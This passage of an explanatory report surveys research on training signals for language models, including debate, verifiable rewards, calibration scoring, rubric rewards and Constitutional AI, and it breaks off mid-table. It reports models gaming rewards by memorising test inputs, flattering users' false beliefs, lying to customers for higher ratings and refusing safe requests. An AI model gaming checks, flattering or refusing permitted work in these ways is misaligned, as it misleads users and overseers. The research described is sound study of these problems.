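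The judges in this experiment lacked information that the debaters had, and much of the benefit may have come from seeing verified quotations. Other results support this explanation. In 2022, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues showed people short, human-written debates about passages that the participants could consult for a limited time, and the arguments did not make the participants more accurate. A 2024 study led by Kenton, *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, found that debate helped AI judges answer questions about hidden passages. On tasks such as mathematics, where the judge could see the same material as the debaters, debate had mixed results compared with letting the judge answer alone.

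Debate may also help people who begin with a false belief, although probably less than it helps others. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), Rahman, Issaka and colleagues asked people to judge claims about COVID-19. Judges were about 10 percentage points more accurate after a debate than after hearing from a single AI adviser. The improvement was about 15 points for judges with mainstream views and 5 for those sceptical of them. So raters who share a user's misconception can still learn from evidence, but debate is unlikely to remove all of their bias.

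A more theoretical worry is the obfuscated arguments problem, in which a dishonest debater makes an argument so complicated that the honest one cannot find the error in a reasonable time. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras designed a form of debate to avoid this problem in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025). They prove that the honest side can win with about as much computation as its opponent, but only if the argument is stable, meaning roughly that small errors in judging its parts do not change the conclusion. It is unclear how many real questions meet this condition.

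Developers can also train a model to make its answers easier to check. Leike describes an experiment on school mathematics with three models. Researchers trained one to solve each problem correctly and convince a small verifier, another to convince the verifier of a wrong solution, and the verifier to tell correct solutions from wrong ones. As training continued, people who had 45 seconds to judge each solution became faster and more accurate. When the researchers rewarded a model only for correct answers, people became less accurate. But the model trained for checkability also solved noticeably fewer problems than it could have. The experiment relied on known answers throughout, so it used a second signal to make human judgement more reliable.

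### Demonstrations and pretraining text

InstructGPT's developers used human writing as well as human choices during reinforcement learning. In the notation used earlier, the final version maximised

E[r] − (1/β) KL(policy ‖ base policy) + γ E[ln policy(pretraining text)]

The last term rewards the policy for giving a high probability to passages from its pretraining data, and γ sets the term's weight. The developers added it because reinforcement learning had made the model worse at some standard tests of reading comprehension and translation. In one comparison, a suitable γ reversed the losses on two reading tests while reducing reward only slightly. A stronger KL penalty lowered reward much more and never fully reversed the losses, probably because it compares policies only on the prompts used in reinforcement learning, while the pretraining data covers many other subjects.

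The pretraining term protects existing abilities, but it doesn't reliably indicate which of two answers is true. It may favour a misconception that is common online.

Demonstrations say more about what a good answer looks like. Figures in OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022) let us compare them with preference labels:

| Model | Truthful answers on TruthfulQA | Invented facts in tasks based on a given text |
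|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 22% | 41% |
| Trained on demonstrations | 21% | 8% |
| InstructGPT, with preference labels added | 41% | 17% |

Training on preference labels roughly doubled a model's truthfulness on questions about common misconceptions, which is good evidence that human approval can improve accuracy. But the model also invented facts about twice as often as the one trained only on demonstrations. Neither preference labels nor demonstrations produced better results on both measures.

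In *Provably Mitigating Overoptimization in RLHF* (2024), Zhihan Liu, Miao Lu and colleagues prove that imitating suitable examples can limit overoptimisation. Their method assumes that many rewards fit the labels about equally well. It searches for a policy that does well under a pessimistic choice among these rewards, penalising those that rate the policy much higher than a set of baseline responses.

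This penalty turns out to be an ordinary imitation loss. Let V be the highest value of E[r] − (1/β) KL that any policy can reach under a given reward. The exact solution from earlier implies that, for the best policy,

r(y) − V = (1/β) ln(policy(y) / base policy(y))

Averaging over the baseline responses and reversing the sign gives

V − average r = −(1/β) × average ln policy(y) + constant

The left side measures how much better the policy looks than the baseline responses. The right side falls when the policy gives those responses a higher probability. A developer can therefore discourage suspiciously high rewards by adding a standard imitation loss to DPO. The proof requires the labels to cover the kinds of responses a good policy would give, and it assumes the usual relationship between raters' choices and their true preferences.

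How much the imitation loss reduces sycophancy depends on the baseline responses. In the example of the user with a false belief, raters prefer agreement 62% of the time and β = 4, so DPO alone gives 88% agreement. Adding an imitation loss with weight 0.5 reduces agreement to 12% if experts wrote the baseline responses and always corrected the user. In their experiments, however, Zhihan Liu and colleagues trained the model to imitate the responses that raters had preferred. These would agree with the user 62% of the time, so the same loss would reduce agreement only to 66%, and no weight could bring it below 62%. Used this way, the imitation loss limits how much training exaggerates the raters' bias, but it keeps the bias itself and adds no second signal.

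### Real photographs as a reference

In *When Preference Labels Fall Short*, Chen, Deng and colleagues (2026) tested training an image generator on data that people made rather than compared. They point out that raters usually choose between two generated images, so even the preferred image may have obvious faults. They instead paired professional photographs with damaged copies, in which an older image model had redrawn the most noticeable part. They first trained the model toward the photographs in general, then used DPO to make it favour each photograph over its damaged copy.

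On nearly every automatic measure, two versions of the image generator Stable Diffusion trained on 512 such pairs matched or beat versions trained with DPO on 851,000 human-labelled pairs. For the larger generator, a score for perceptual image quality rose by 0.17 with photographs and fell by 0.13 with human labels. In a small study with 18 participants, people also preferred the larger generator trained on photographs to the alternatives.

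However, the comparison varied the training method as well as the data. When Chen and colleagues applied their two-step method to generated images from the preference dataset, one measure of predicted human preference rose more than it had with photographs (0.61 compared with 0.39), but perceptual quality did not improve. Popular AI-generated images from a sharing website beat the photographs on both measures. The photographs were also selected partly on human preferences, because the researchers chose the 512 pairs using a model fitted to people's choices. They conclude that real images complement human judgement but do not replace it.

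Of the possible second signals, demonstrations, pretraining text and photographs differ least from preference labels because people still supply all the information. Developers don't need to build a test or trust an AI's judgment, and the standard pipeline for language models already includes demonstrations and pretraining text. But these sources contain only existing examples, so they may not show which of a policy's two new answers is correct when both resemble expert writing.

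### Tasks that raters cannot judge

Few of these experiments show how much of the gap a remedy closed, because measuring this requires results both without the remedy and with perfect judgement. In Kenton and colleagues' mathematics experiment, where the judge was an AI, the remedy closed about 45% of the gap in peak accuracy. In the study by Khan and colleagues, debate raised human judges' accuracy from 60% to 88%, closing 70% of the gap to perfect accuracy. Those judges answered a fixed set of questions, and nobody trained a policy on their verdicts.

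In each case the researchers also knew the right answers. They made judging hard by hiding a passage, limiting the time or using a weaker model as the judge. Leike warns that this kind of test will not work indefinitely, because it needs experts or real outcomes to show which answers are right, and at some point neither may be available.

Leike's team at OpenAI trained a small model on correct labels, had it label new examples, and trained a larger model on those labels. The larger model became more accurate than the small one on a range of language tasks, but only slightly more accurate at predicting which response people prefer. Leike argues that if human raters come to resemble the small model, a capable model trained on their labels will perform well below its ability. He considers the result some evidence that RLHF "will not, in fact, scale", but calls this reasoning by analogy because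 people differ from small models.

By January 2026, Leike was more optimistic about alignment in general. *Alignment is not solved* reports that automated tests found far less misbehaviour in models from late 2025 than in those from earlier that year, and that simple changes to the training data had large effects. One of the main fixes used AI-generated data to train the reward model, so this progress did not come from human labels alone. Leike's team at Anthropic spent much of 2025 on hard tasks without a clear right answer, but made little progress. Leike hopes to avoid this problem by building an AI researcher of about human ability, whose work people can still understand, and having it find better methods.

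Christiano has become more worried. *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026) summarises an interview from November in which Christiano expected better graders to help for the next few generations of models, but gave no single current approach better than even odds of keeping superintelligence under control. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) warns that training agents to maximise reward could lead them to pursue other goals that correlate with reward. This concern applies whether the reward comes from a person or a unit test, so switching to automatic checks would not remove it.

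## Experiments that add checks of correctness or outcomes

A computer can check the answers to some tasks that raters cannot judge reliably. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to reinforcement learning, recommends using such checks as rewards, known as verifiable rewards, wherever a task allows it. A check costs almost nothing to run and always gives the same answer the same score, and a developer can work out in advance what behavior it will encourage.

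### One program scored two ways

Suppose a user asks for a function that returns the median of a list of numbers. Answer A explains every line but gives the wrong result for lists of even length, while answer B is terse and correct. Raters who read the code without running it prefer A 69% of the time, so a reward model trained on their preferences scores A about 0.8 higher. Unit tests that include an even-length list give A a reward of 0 and B a reward of 1.

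If the base policy is equally likely to give either answer and β is 4, a policy trained on the preference reward alone gives A 96% of the time, while one trained on the tests alone gives B 98% of the time. If a developer adds the two rewards, multiplying the test result by a weight w, the policy favors B only when w is above 0.8. With w = 0.5 it still gives A 77% of the time, and with w = 2 it gives B 99% of the time. The weight has to be large enough to overcome the raters' bias, but a developer can't tell from the labels how large that bias is.

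Ranking the rewards avoids this problem. *G3PO* (2026) compares weighted sums with a lexicographic order, in which the second reward matters only between responses that tie on the first. If correctness comes first, B beats A however much raters like A, and their preferences still determine the order of two correct programs. Neither method helps if the tests are poor. If the tests had included only lists of odd length, both programs would have passed, and the raters' bias would have determined which ranked higher.

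### DeepSeek-R1

Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, describe two models. The first, R1-Zero, started from a pretrained model and used no further demonstrations or preference labels. Its reward came from two rules with equal weight, one for a correct final answer and one for the required format. For each question the model wrote 16 responses, and training compared each response with the rest of its group:

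advantage = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation

Leaving the format rule aside, if 4 of the 16 answers are correct, each correct one has an advantage of about 1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6, so training makes the correct ones more likely. If all 16 are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that question.

R1-Zero's accuracy on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition for school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training. But its reasoning was hard to read and sometimes switched between English and Chinese, and it was weak at tasks such as writing. DeepSeek therefore trained R1 in several stages:

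| Stage | Source of the training signal |
|---|---|
| First imitation | Thousands of readable worked solutions |
| First reinforcement learning | Rule-based rewards, plus a reward for keeping to one language |
| Second imitation | About 600,000 reasoning examples, filtered for correct answers, and 200,000 others |
| Second reinforcement learning | 1,700 steps with rule-based rewards for reasoning; preference rewards only in the last 400 |

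Guo and colleagues added the preference rewards late in training because they found that longer training on them could lead to reward hacking. In one run of about 700 steps, the score from their helpfulness reward model kept rising while the policy's success on competitive programming problems fell. They used no learned reward model for reasoning tasks.

This is a warning about learned rewards, but it is weaker evidence about human raters, because an earlier model, DeepSeek-V3, labeled the helpfulness data instead of people. It compared the two responses in each pair four times, with their order shuffled. The team kept 66,000 pairs with a clear difference and balanced the lengths of the chosen and rejected responses. A policy could have exploited the AI judge's mistakes or the reward model's failures to match its judgments.

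Results from successive versions of R1 suggest that each reward mainly improved what it measured. The first round of reinforcement learning raised AIME accuracy from 59% to 74% but lowered the score on Arena-Hard, where an AI judge compares answers to open-ended requests, from 77.0 to 73.2. The second round, which added the preference rewards, left AIME almost unchanged (78.1% to 79.8%) but raised Arena-Hard from 75.6 to 92.3. Some of the Arena-Hard gain may reflect similarity between the preference labels and the benchmark's grading, since DeepSeek-V3 had labelled the preference pairs using Arena-Hard's prompt format.

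### Tülu 3

DeepSeek's stages mix several changes at once. Lambert, Morrison and colleagues (2024), in *Tülu 3*, used a simpler sequence and released the model from each stage. They began with demonstrations, continued with DPO on preference pairs, and finished with reinforcement learning on checks. The last stage keeps the usual KL penalty but replaces the reward model with a function that returns 10 for a correct response and 0 otherwise. Its roughly 30,000 prompts came from two mathematics datasets and a set of instructions with testable constraints, such as writing exactly three paragraphs. (The paper counts 354,192 preference pairs. Lambert's textbook gives rounder and quite different figures for both stages.)

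The scores below are for the version with 8 billion parameters:

| Benchmark | Demonstrations | Preference pairs added | Checks added |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 76.2 | 84.3 | 87.6 |
| MATH (competition problems) | 31.5 | 42.0 | 43.7 |
| IFEval (testable instructions) | 72.8 | 81.1 | 82.4 |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 46.8 | 56.1 | 55.0 |
| AlpacaEval 2 (AI judge of open-ended answers) | 12.4 | 33.5 | 34.5 |
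| Safety (average of six tests) | 93.1 | 87.2 | 85.5 |

The preference stage produced most of the improvement, even in mathematics. This comparison favours preferences because that stage came first and could make the easier gains. Many of the preference prompts were also about mathematics or testable instructions, and the new pairs came from a synthetic pipeline in which a model annotated them. But in the largest version, with 405 billion parameters, the MATH score fell from 63.4 to 59.9 after the preference stage and rose to 67.3 after the stage that added checks. At 70 billion parameters, adding the checks did not change the overall average.

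Lambert and colleagues also tested adding a reward model's score to the answer check. On GSM8K, the check alone did better across a range of KL penalties, and adding the score made the results noisier. The answer key already covers everything GSM8K measures, so a preference score can only pull training away from correct answers.

Checks did not prevent overoptimisation either. When Lambert and colleagues weakened the KL penalty, the policy moved further from its starting point and its average score across all benchmarks usually fell. Some of the smaller models reached 89.4% on GSM8K but tended to do worse on other tests, and the team released a version that scored 87.6%. The check still measured mathematical ability accurately in these runs, but it did not measure the other abilities that declined during training.

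### Preferences, checks and both together

Both recipes changed the prompts along with the reward, so either could have caused any gain. *Where and What to Reward?* (Yin, Fu and colleagues, 2026) varied them separately. The team trained Qwen3-4B-Base, a pretrained model with 4 billion parameters, on 5,000 prompts with the same algorithm each time. The prompts came from competition mathematics, general questions with known answers, or ordinary chat. The reward came from an answer check or from a public reward model trained on preferences, which was not given the correct answers.

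| Prompts and reward | MATH500 | AIME | MBPP (programming) | AlpacaEval 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 71.6 | 7.7 | 44.1 | 4.3 |
| Mathematics, check | 79.8 | 14.3 | 61.1 | 29.9 |
| Mathematics, reward model | 78.8 | 12.5 | 57.6 | 34.3 |
| Chat, reward model | 79.2 | 11.7 | 56.4 | 61.2 |
| Half mathematics with check, half chat with reward model | 81.0 | 14.1 | 59.6 | 46.5 |
| Half mathematics, half chat, reward model for both | 78.6 | 12.9 | 56.6 | 54.0 |
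| Mathematics with check, then chat with reward model | 83.2 | 14.7 | 59.9 | 48.8 |

Replacing the check with the reward model on the same mathematics prompts lowered the MATH500 score by one point. Training on chat prompts scored by the reward model also nearly matched training with the check. These results are the best evidence against the claim that a policy needs an answer key to improve at mathematics. Yin and colleagues suggest that a strong reward model may already contain information about correctness. The check was slightly better on the hardest problems, but its lead over chat training on AIME was only about two problems out of 90. On open-ended requests, runs that used only a check scored at most 35.1, compared with 61.2 for training on chat prompts with the reward model.

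Combining the rewards gave the best mathematics scores. On the same prompts, half of which were mathematics, using the check for the mathematics half raised MATH500 by 2.4 points and lowered AlpacaEval by 7.5. Training on the check first and the reward model second raised mathematics scores further, although that policy had twice as much training as the others. When the reward model came first, the second stage of training on mathematics lowered AlpacaEval from 61.2 to 52.2.

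These runs were short, with about 61,000 responses each, compared with more than 5 million for R1-Zero, and exploitation of a reward model tends to appear later in training. In Kenton and colleagues' experiment, accuracy under an AI judge improved at first and then collapsed. Much of the gain probably came from bringing out abilities the base model already had. Training on mathematics with a check raised scores on HumanEval, a programming test, by 24 points, although the prompts contained almost no programming. AI judges scored the open-ended answers, so the high AlpacaEval results don't show that the answers were accurate or honest. A second judge produced the same ranking but a smaller gap, scoring chat training at 21.9 and training with checks at 11.4 or lower.

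### Scoring individual steps

A check on the final answer gives no credit to a solution that goes wrong only at the end, and full credit to one that reaches the right answer through bad reasoning. In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman and colleagues (2023) had people mark each step of a model's mathematical solutions as correct, incorrect or neutral. They collected about 800,000 marks and used them to train a process reward model to predict whether each step was right.

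The score for a whole solution is the product of the probabilities that each step is correct. Ten steps that each have a 95% chance of being correct give a score of 0.60, and lowering one of them to 20% reduces the score to 0.13. When the researchers used these scores to choose among 1,860 attempts at each problem, they picked a correct solution 78.2% of the time, compared with 72.4% using a reward model trained only on final answers and 69.6% choosing the most common answer. They did not train a policy against the scores.

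Human labellers gave the marks, but they judged whether each step was valid rather than which solution they preferred. The marks therefore count as a second signal, though one that depends on the labellers' skill. A single step is usually easier to check than a whole solution, but if labellers can't follow a proof, asking them about each step won't give them the knowledge they lack.

A process reward model is still a learned reward, so Guo and colleagues avoided using one for reasoning tasks. *G3PO* uses a process reward model alongside a correctness check. If correctness takes priority, the check limits the damage that an inflated step score can do.

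### Rewards for calibrated confidence

A model trained against an answer key can learn to be right without learning to recognise when it is likely to be wrong. If a correct answer scores 1 and anything else scores 0, a guess with a 10% chance of being correct scores 0.1 on average, while admitting ignorance scores 0. The model therefore does best by always guessing, and it loses no reward by sounding certain.

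Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, had the model state a confidence q between 0 and 1 with each answer, and changed the reward to

reward = c − (q − c)²

where c is 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it is wrong. The squared term is the Brier score, a standard measure of forecasts. A 10% guess presented with 90% confidence now earns about −0.63 on average, and the same guess presented with 10% confidence earns 0.01.

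More generally, if an answer has probability p of being correct, the average reward is highest when the stated confidence q equals p, and that reward is p². Because p² grows with p, the model still earns the most by giving the answer most likely to be right. Damani and colleagues point out that some other penalties would remove this incentive. With a logarithmic penalty, an answer that is certain to be wrong earns 0 if the model states zero confidence. An answer with an even chance of being right, given with 50% confidence, earns 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19 on average, so the model would earn more by deliberately answering wrongly.

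They tested the reward on Qwen2.5-7B, using 20,000 questions that require facts from two paragraphs. They removed one or both paragraphs from two-thirds of the questions, which gave the model good reason to be unsure. The calibration error below is the average gap between stated confidence and actual accuracy. The columns marked "new" are averages over six other datasets.

| Training | Accuracy | Calibration error | Accuracy, new | Calibration error, new |
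|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Correctness only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| Correctness and confidence | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

On the trained task, the new reward nearly eliminated the calibration error with almost no loss of accuracy. In a second experiment, on mathematics, the error fell from 0.26 to 0.10. The correctness reward made the model less well calibrated on unfamiliar datasets than it had been before training. A second signal can therefore introduce a new fault. In this case, a better scoring rule greatly reduced the fault without any preference labels. However, the resulting model's calibration was still off by 21 points on unfamiliar questions, and the method needs an answer key for training.

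### Where checks run out

Many requests have no reference answer to check against. Even in mathematics, Guo and colleagues at DeepSeek left proofs out of the training problems because their correctness was hard to determine. Writing was even harder to assess, and for tasks without a reliable signal they relied on human-written or human-checked examples and limited reinforcement learning to a few hundred steps. Developers can break some open-ended tasks into written criteria, but an AI then has to judge whether each response meets them.

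A check need not be perfect. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) concludes that training language models is robust to erroneous rewards. For example, suppose a check passes 90% of correct programs and 20% of wrong ones, and its errors don't otherwise depend on what the programs contain. Correct programs then earn an average reward of 0.9 and wrong ones 0.2, so training still favors correct programs, though less strongly than with a perfect check.

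The same error rate does more harm when the errors share a cause. Suppose the 20% of wrong programs that pass all recognise the test inputs and return stored answers. Each earns the full reward every time, so if correct programs are rare in the base policy, training will mostly teach the model to cheat in this way. Some deployed models have learned such tricks. A check's overall error rate on ordinary outputs is therefore a poor predictor of its error rate once training favours outputs that exploit its mistakes.

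Developers can make it harder for incorrect programs to pass by improving the tests. For programming problems without public test cases, DeepSeek had a model write candidate test inputs. It discarded the ones that known correct programs failed, then kept those that exposed errors in known incorrect programs. In Wen and colleagues' comparison, a model trained with the full set of tests wrote programs that misled evaluators much less than those from a model trained with two easy tests, which suggests that better tests help.

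Gains in mathematics or programming do not reliably spread to honesty. In the smaller Tülu 3 model, the preference stage raised the truthfulness score by nine points, but the later stage with correctness checks slightly lowered the scores for truthfulness and safety. Yin and colleagues found that training on mathematics raised the AlpacaEval score for open-ended answers from 4.3 to 29.9, but they did not measure sycophancy. A model that solves equations correctly can still tell a user that a bad business plan is excellent, because the mathematics reward does not discourage flattery.

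### Ratings after the consequences

Advice usually can't be checked against a known correct answer, but an evaluator can wait to see its consequences before rating it. In the simulated shop of *RLHS*, ratings given after a simulated outcome led the model to admit when a product did not suit the customer. In a hypothetical case, a customer asks whether a television has 8K resolution, and it does not. If the evaluator rates the answer immediately, a false "yes" might score 9 out of 10 and an honest "no" only 6. After the customer has lived with the result, the scores might be 2 and 7. The honest answer now scores higher, even though the evaluator has gained no expertise.

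The shop was one of three advisory tasks in the study, and the benefit to users held across all three while satisfaction stayed high. The researchers confirmed this in experiments with people and found some evidence that training on one task improved behaviour on others. But the method depends on the simulator's accuracy. If the simulator wrongly predicts that the customer will be happy with the television, training will again reward lying. The researchers also caution that a simple simulation may miss effects that develop over many stages, as those of career or medical decisions often do.

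In "Welcome to the Era of Experience" (2025), David Silver and Richard Sutton argue for training agents on the consequences of their actions, at a much larger scale. They want agents to act over long periods and learn from measurements of the world. They object to rewards based on "human prejudgement", in which a person scores an action before seeing what it leads to, because an agent trained this way cannot discover a strategy that its raters would underrate. An agent that helps someone get fit might instead earn reward for changes in their heart rate, sleep and daily steps. The user could then report how satisfied they were, and the system would adjust which measurements count.

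*"The Era of Experience" has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, a reply to Silver and Sutton, accepts that future agents may be more like the game-playing program MuZero than like language models. Its author strongly disputes that anyone knows, even in outline, how to make such agents obey people or care about their welfare. The author was less worried about the dishonesty of o3, an OpenAI reasoning model, and suggests that companies could train against obvious lying and cheating the same way they train for correct mathematics, because feedback on both is readily available.

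In the fitness example, a heart monitor is useful as a second signal because fluent writing doesn't affect its readings, so its errors differ from a rater's. But somebody had to choose a lower resting heart rate as the goal, and an agent could achieve it by recommending a drug that slows the heart. If the user's satisfaction then determines which measurements count, the reward again depends on human approval, though indirectly, and the agent can raise its reward by making the user feel satisfied. Measuring consequences therefore reduces mistakes about what happened, but people still have to judge which consequences are good.

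### Preference labels as a repair

When someone has chosen the wrong measurement, preference labels can help correct it. Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, give the example of a driving system rewarded for average speed as a stand-in for smooth traffic. It could raise the average by having vehicles block the ramps onto a motorway, so that fewer cars join. Their method keeps the hand-written reward and learns a correction:

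repaired reward = written reward + correction

In each round, the method trains a policy on the current reward and collects comparisons between its behaviour and that of a reference policy, which can be mediocre. Training keeps the correction to the written reward close to zero where that reward agrees with the preferences. Where they disagree, it mainly lowers the score of the behaviour people disliked. For example, if the written reward gives 10 to blocking the ramp and 8 to letting cars merge, but people prefer merging, the correction will subtract more than 2 from blocking and leave merging almost unchanged.

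The approach suits written rewards that are mostly accurate but too high in a few cases. On a set of tasks designed to provoke reward hacking, it matched or outperformed both learning a reward from preferences alone and other ways of repairing the written reward, and it needed substantially fewer comparisons. The tasks were control problems rather than conversations with a language model. The researchers generated the preference labels from the true reward using the Bradley-Terry formula, so the simulated raters made random errors but had no consistent bias.

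Real raters can repair a reward only if they notice what is wrong with it. A person watching the traffic would see cars queuing on the ramp, which the average speed leaves out. The raters in the median example saw no fault that the tests had missed. If a developer used their labels to repair the test-based reward, the method would treat the tests as mistaken and lower the correct program's score.

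## Experiments that add written rules applied by an AI

Medical advice rarely has a single right answer to check against, but doctors can often say what a good answer should include. People can write such requirements down as rules and use an AI judge to compare the policy's outputs with them. The judgements then serve as labels for training a reward model or directly as the reward. The rules may be broad principles, such as choosing the less harmful response, or a rubric, which is a list of criteria that the judge checks one by one to score a response. The training signal depends on both the rules and the judge's knowledge, so either can introduce errors.

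### One answer scored against a rubric

In *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained models on about 20,000 medical questions, each with its own rubric. One question asks how much sodium bicarbonate a 65 kg man with severe metabolic acidosis (a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood) should get in the first four hours. The standard formula gives 780 milliequivalents (mEq), but the reference answer recommends starting with about 150, because correcting the acidity too quickly is risky.

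Suppose one answer works out the 780 mEq correctly and recommends giving all of it, without a warning. Another recommends 150 mEq and explains the danger of giving more, but shows no calculation. The weights below are the ones that Gunjal and colleagues assigned to each category of criterion:

| Criterion | Weight | Full dose, no warning | Safe dose, no calculation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applies the right formula | 1.0 | met | |
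| Recommends about 150 mEq | 1.0 | | met |
| Explains why the first dose is partial | 0.7 | | met |
| Shows the calculation | 0.7 | met | |
| Uses the patient's data | 0.7 | met | |
| Interprets the base deficit | 0.3 | | |
| Does not ignore the risk of overcorrection | 0.9 | | met |
| Total | 5.3 | 2.4 | 2.6 |

The reward is the weight of the criteria met divided by the total weight, which gives 0.45 for the dangerous answer and 0.49 for the safe one. The scores are close because a correct calculation can make up for a harmful recommendation. A stricter judge would lower the dangerous answer's score to 0.32, because the full criterion for showing the calculation includes going on to the adjusted dose.

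Gunjal and colleagues also tried showing the judge the whole rubric and asking for a single rating from 1 to 10. This worked better overall than adding up the weights, though it makes the reason for a score harder to see.

### Constitutional AI

Anthropic's *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022) is the best-known early version of this approach. It kept human labels for helpfulness but used AI labels for harmlessness. The researchers took a model trained with RLHF only to be helpful and gave it requests designed to elicit harmful answers. The model criticised each of its answers against one of 16 written principles, then rewrote it. When a user asked for help hacking a neighbour's wifi, for example, the model first suggested an app, then replaced this with a warning about privacy and the law. They then fine-tuned a pretrained model to imitate the rewritten answers.

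That model then wrote two responses to each harmful request, and an AI judge chose between them according to a randomly selected principle. This produced 182,831 comparisons, which the researchers combined with 135,296 human comparisons of helpfulness to train one reward model. The rest of the process was ordinary RLHF.

Crowd workers judged the resulting model less harmful, at a given level of helpfulness, than a model trained on human labels for both qualities. It also explained its objections instead of giving evasive replies. However, the two models' training labels followed different instructions. The workers who supplied the human harm labels picked the more harmless response, which was often the evasive one. The workers who later tested the models were told to prefer responses that engaged with the request. Human labels collected under the newer instructions might have closed part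 of the gap, but the study did not train a model on such labels.

AI labels did not prevent overoptimisation. With too much training, the model became harsh or added stock phrases such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for" to most of its answers to hostile prompts. Overconfident labels made such extremes worse. When the judge reasoned step by step, it almost always gave its choice a probability close to 100%, and the researchers got better results by forcing its probabilities to stay between 40% and 60%. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, a 99% preference implies a reward gap of 4.6, while a 60% preference implies a gap of 0.4.

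### Rule-based rewards

A principle such as "choose the less harmful response" leaves the judge to decide what counts as harm. Mu, Helyar and colleagues (2024), in *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety*, instead broke OpenAI's sample safety rules into narrow statements, such as "the response contains a short apology" or "the response criticises the user". An AI grader estimated the probability φ that each statement was true, and the researchers added these to the score from a reward model trained on human judgements of helpfulness:

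total reward = preference reward + w₁φ₁ + w₂φ₂ + …

The researchers generated good and bad responses to each request, then adjusted the weights w until the total reward ranked the responses as the rules required. Humans labelled only 518 responses, which the researchers used to refine the grader's instructions.

For comparison, they trained another model on safety labels from people who had worked with similar rules for months. Members of the research team then judged both models, along with one that had no safety training, without knowing which was which:

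| Source of safety training | Responses without forbidden content | Safe requests answered | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 93.6% | 98.1% | 95.8 |
| Human labels | 100.0% | 84.7% | 91.7 |
| Rules applied by an AI | 97.3% | 97.0% | 97.1 |

The combined score gives equal importance to avoiding forbidden content and answering safe requests. By this measure, the rule-trained model did best, and the model trained on human labels did worse than the one with no safety training. But the model trained on human labels was the safest of the three, so a developer who considers a harmful answer much worse than an unnecessary refusal might still choose it. On a separate set of unsafe requests from real users, about 4% of the rule-trained model's responses contained forbidden content, compared with 0.2% for the model trained on human labels.

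The human labellers followed the same rules as the AI grader, so the study compares two ways of applying them. Much of the difference in results came from how the data represented those rules. In the first attempt with human labels, the model refused every safe request in the test set. Only a third of the comparisons for safe requests had included a bad refusal, so the reward model had not learned to penalise bad refusals. The researchers added more of them to the data before training the model in the table. An AI grader avoids this problem because it can penalise an unnecessary refusal whenever the policy produces one during training.

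Preference labels were still useful in this system. When Mu and colleagues removed the preference reward for safety-related requests, leaving only the rules, unnecessary refusals rose slightly. They expect rules to be harder to write for subjective tasks such as essays, but a developer could still use rules to ban slang and have human raters judge coherence.

Asking people to label helpfulness and harm separately would not by itself add a second signal. Safe RLHF, introduced by Dai, Pan and colleagues in 2023, fits a reward model to human labels of helpfulness and a separate "cost model" to human labels of harm. Training then raises the reward while keeping the expected cost within a limit. *Self-Guided Adaptive Safety Alignment* (2025) groups Safe RLHF with methods that separate the two qualities, and puts methods that use written rules in a different group. The separation stops a helpful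 tone from outweighing harm in a single judgment, but if raters don't notice the harm, the cost model will miss it too.

### Teaching the model the rules

In both Constitutional AI and rule-based rewards, the policy learns from judgements based on the rules without necessarily learning the rules themselves. *Deliberative alignment* (2024) describes how OpenAI taught the rules directly to its o-series reasoning models. Developers put the relevant safety rules in the prompt and have a model reason about them before answering. They then delete the rules from the prompt and train the model on the remaining prompt, reasoning and answer, so that it learns to recall the rules without being shown them. Finally, they apply reinforcement learning with a reward model that is given the rules.

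In OpenAI's example, a user sends a coded message asking for an untraceable way to pay for an adult website so that the police won't find out. The model decodes the message, recalls the rule against helping people evade the law, and refuses. A model trained only on labelled answers would have to generalise from examples that might not include coded messages.

OpenAI reports that its o1 model resisted malicious requests better and refused fewer harmless ones than GPT-4o and leading models from Anthropic and Google. Those models differed from o1 in many other ways, including their ability to reason at length, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the rules. *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (2025) notes that OpenAI also used the method for GPT-OSS-20B, whose weights it released publicly.

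By 2026, both companies were applying written standards to much more than refusals. In *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues at OpenAI generated conversations that test 15 traits, such as truthfulness and openness to correction, and wrote criteria for each one. In one conversation, a user cannot find a medical study that the assistant had cited. The criteria reward the assistant for plainly retracting the claim and not inventing new citations.

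These conversations replaced 5% of the usual reinforcement learning data, and a baseline model received the same amount of training on the usual data alone. The new model scored higher on 44 of 53 independent tests of alignment and safety, and its average score across all 53 was 9.1 percentage points higher. The improvement was statistically significant on 30 tests, while three showed a significant decline. In another run, the added conversations were only about health, yet the model cheated less on programming tasks and improved on other tests unrelated to health. This is strong evidence that rubric rewards can improve behaviour beyond the situations they describe. But the baseline was trained on OpenAI's usual data mixture, so the experiment measures what the rubrics add to that mixture rather than to preference labels alone.

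In 2026, Anthropic reported experiments that taught a model the written standards before fine-tuning it on examples of good behaviour. This method uses the rules as training text as well as a standard for judging outputs. Misbehaviour in Anthropic's tests fell from 68% to 5% for one open model and from 54% to 7% for another. Fine-tuning based on the imitation stage of deliberative alignment, without the earlier teaching, left the rates at 48% and 14%. Both models were from the Qwen family, so these figures do not describe Anthropic's Claude models.

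### Rubrics and checklists against other rewards

A rubric might help by giving the judge new information or by directing its attention to what matters. The results of Gunjal and colleagues help separate the two. They trained Qwen2.5-7B with different rewards and tested it on 1,000 conversations from HealthBench, a medical benchmark that scores responses against rubrics written by physicians:

| Source of the reward | HealthBench score |
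|---|---|
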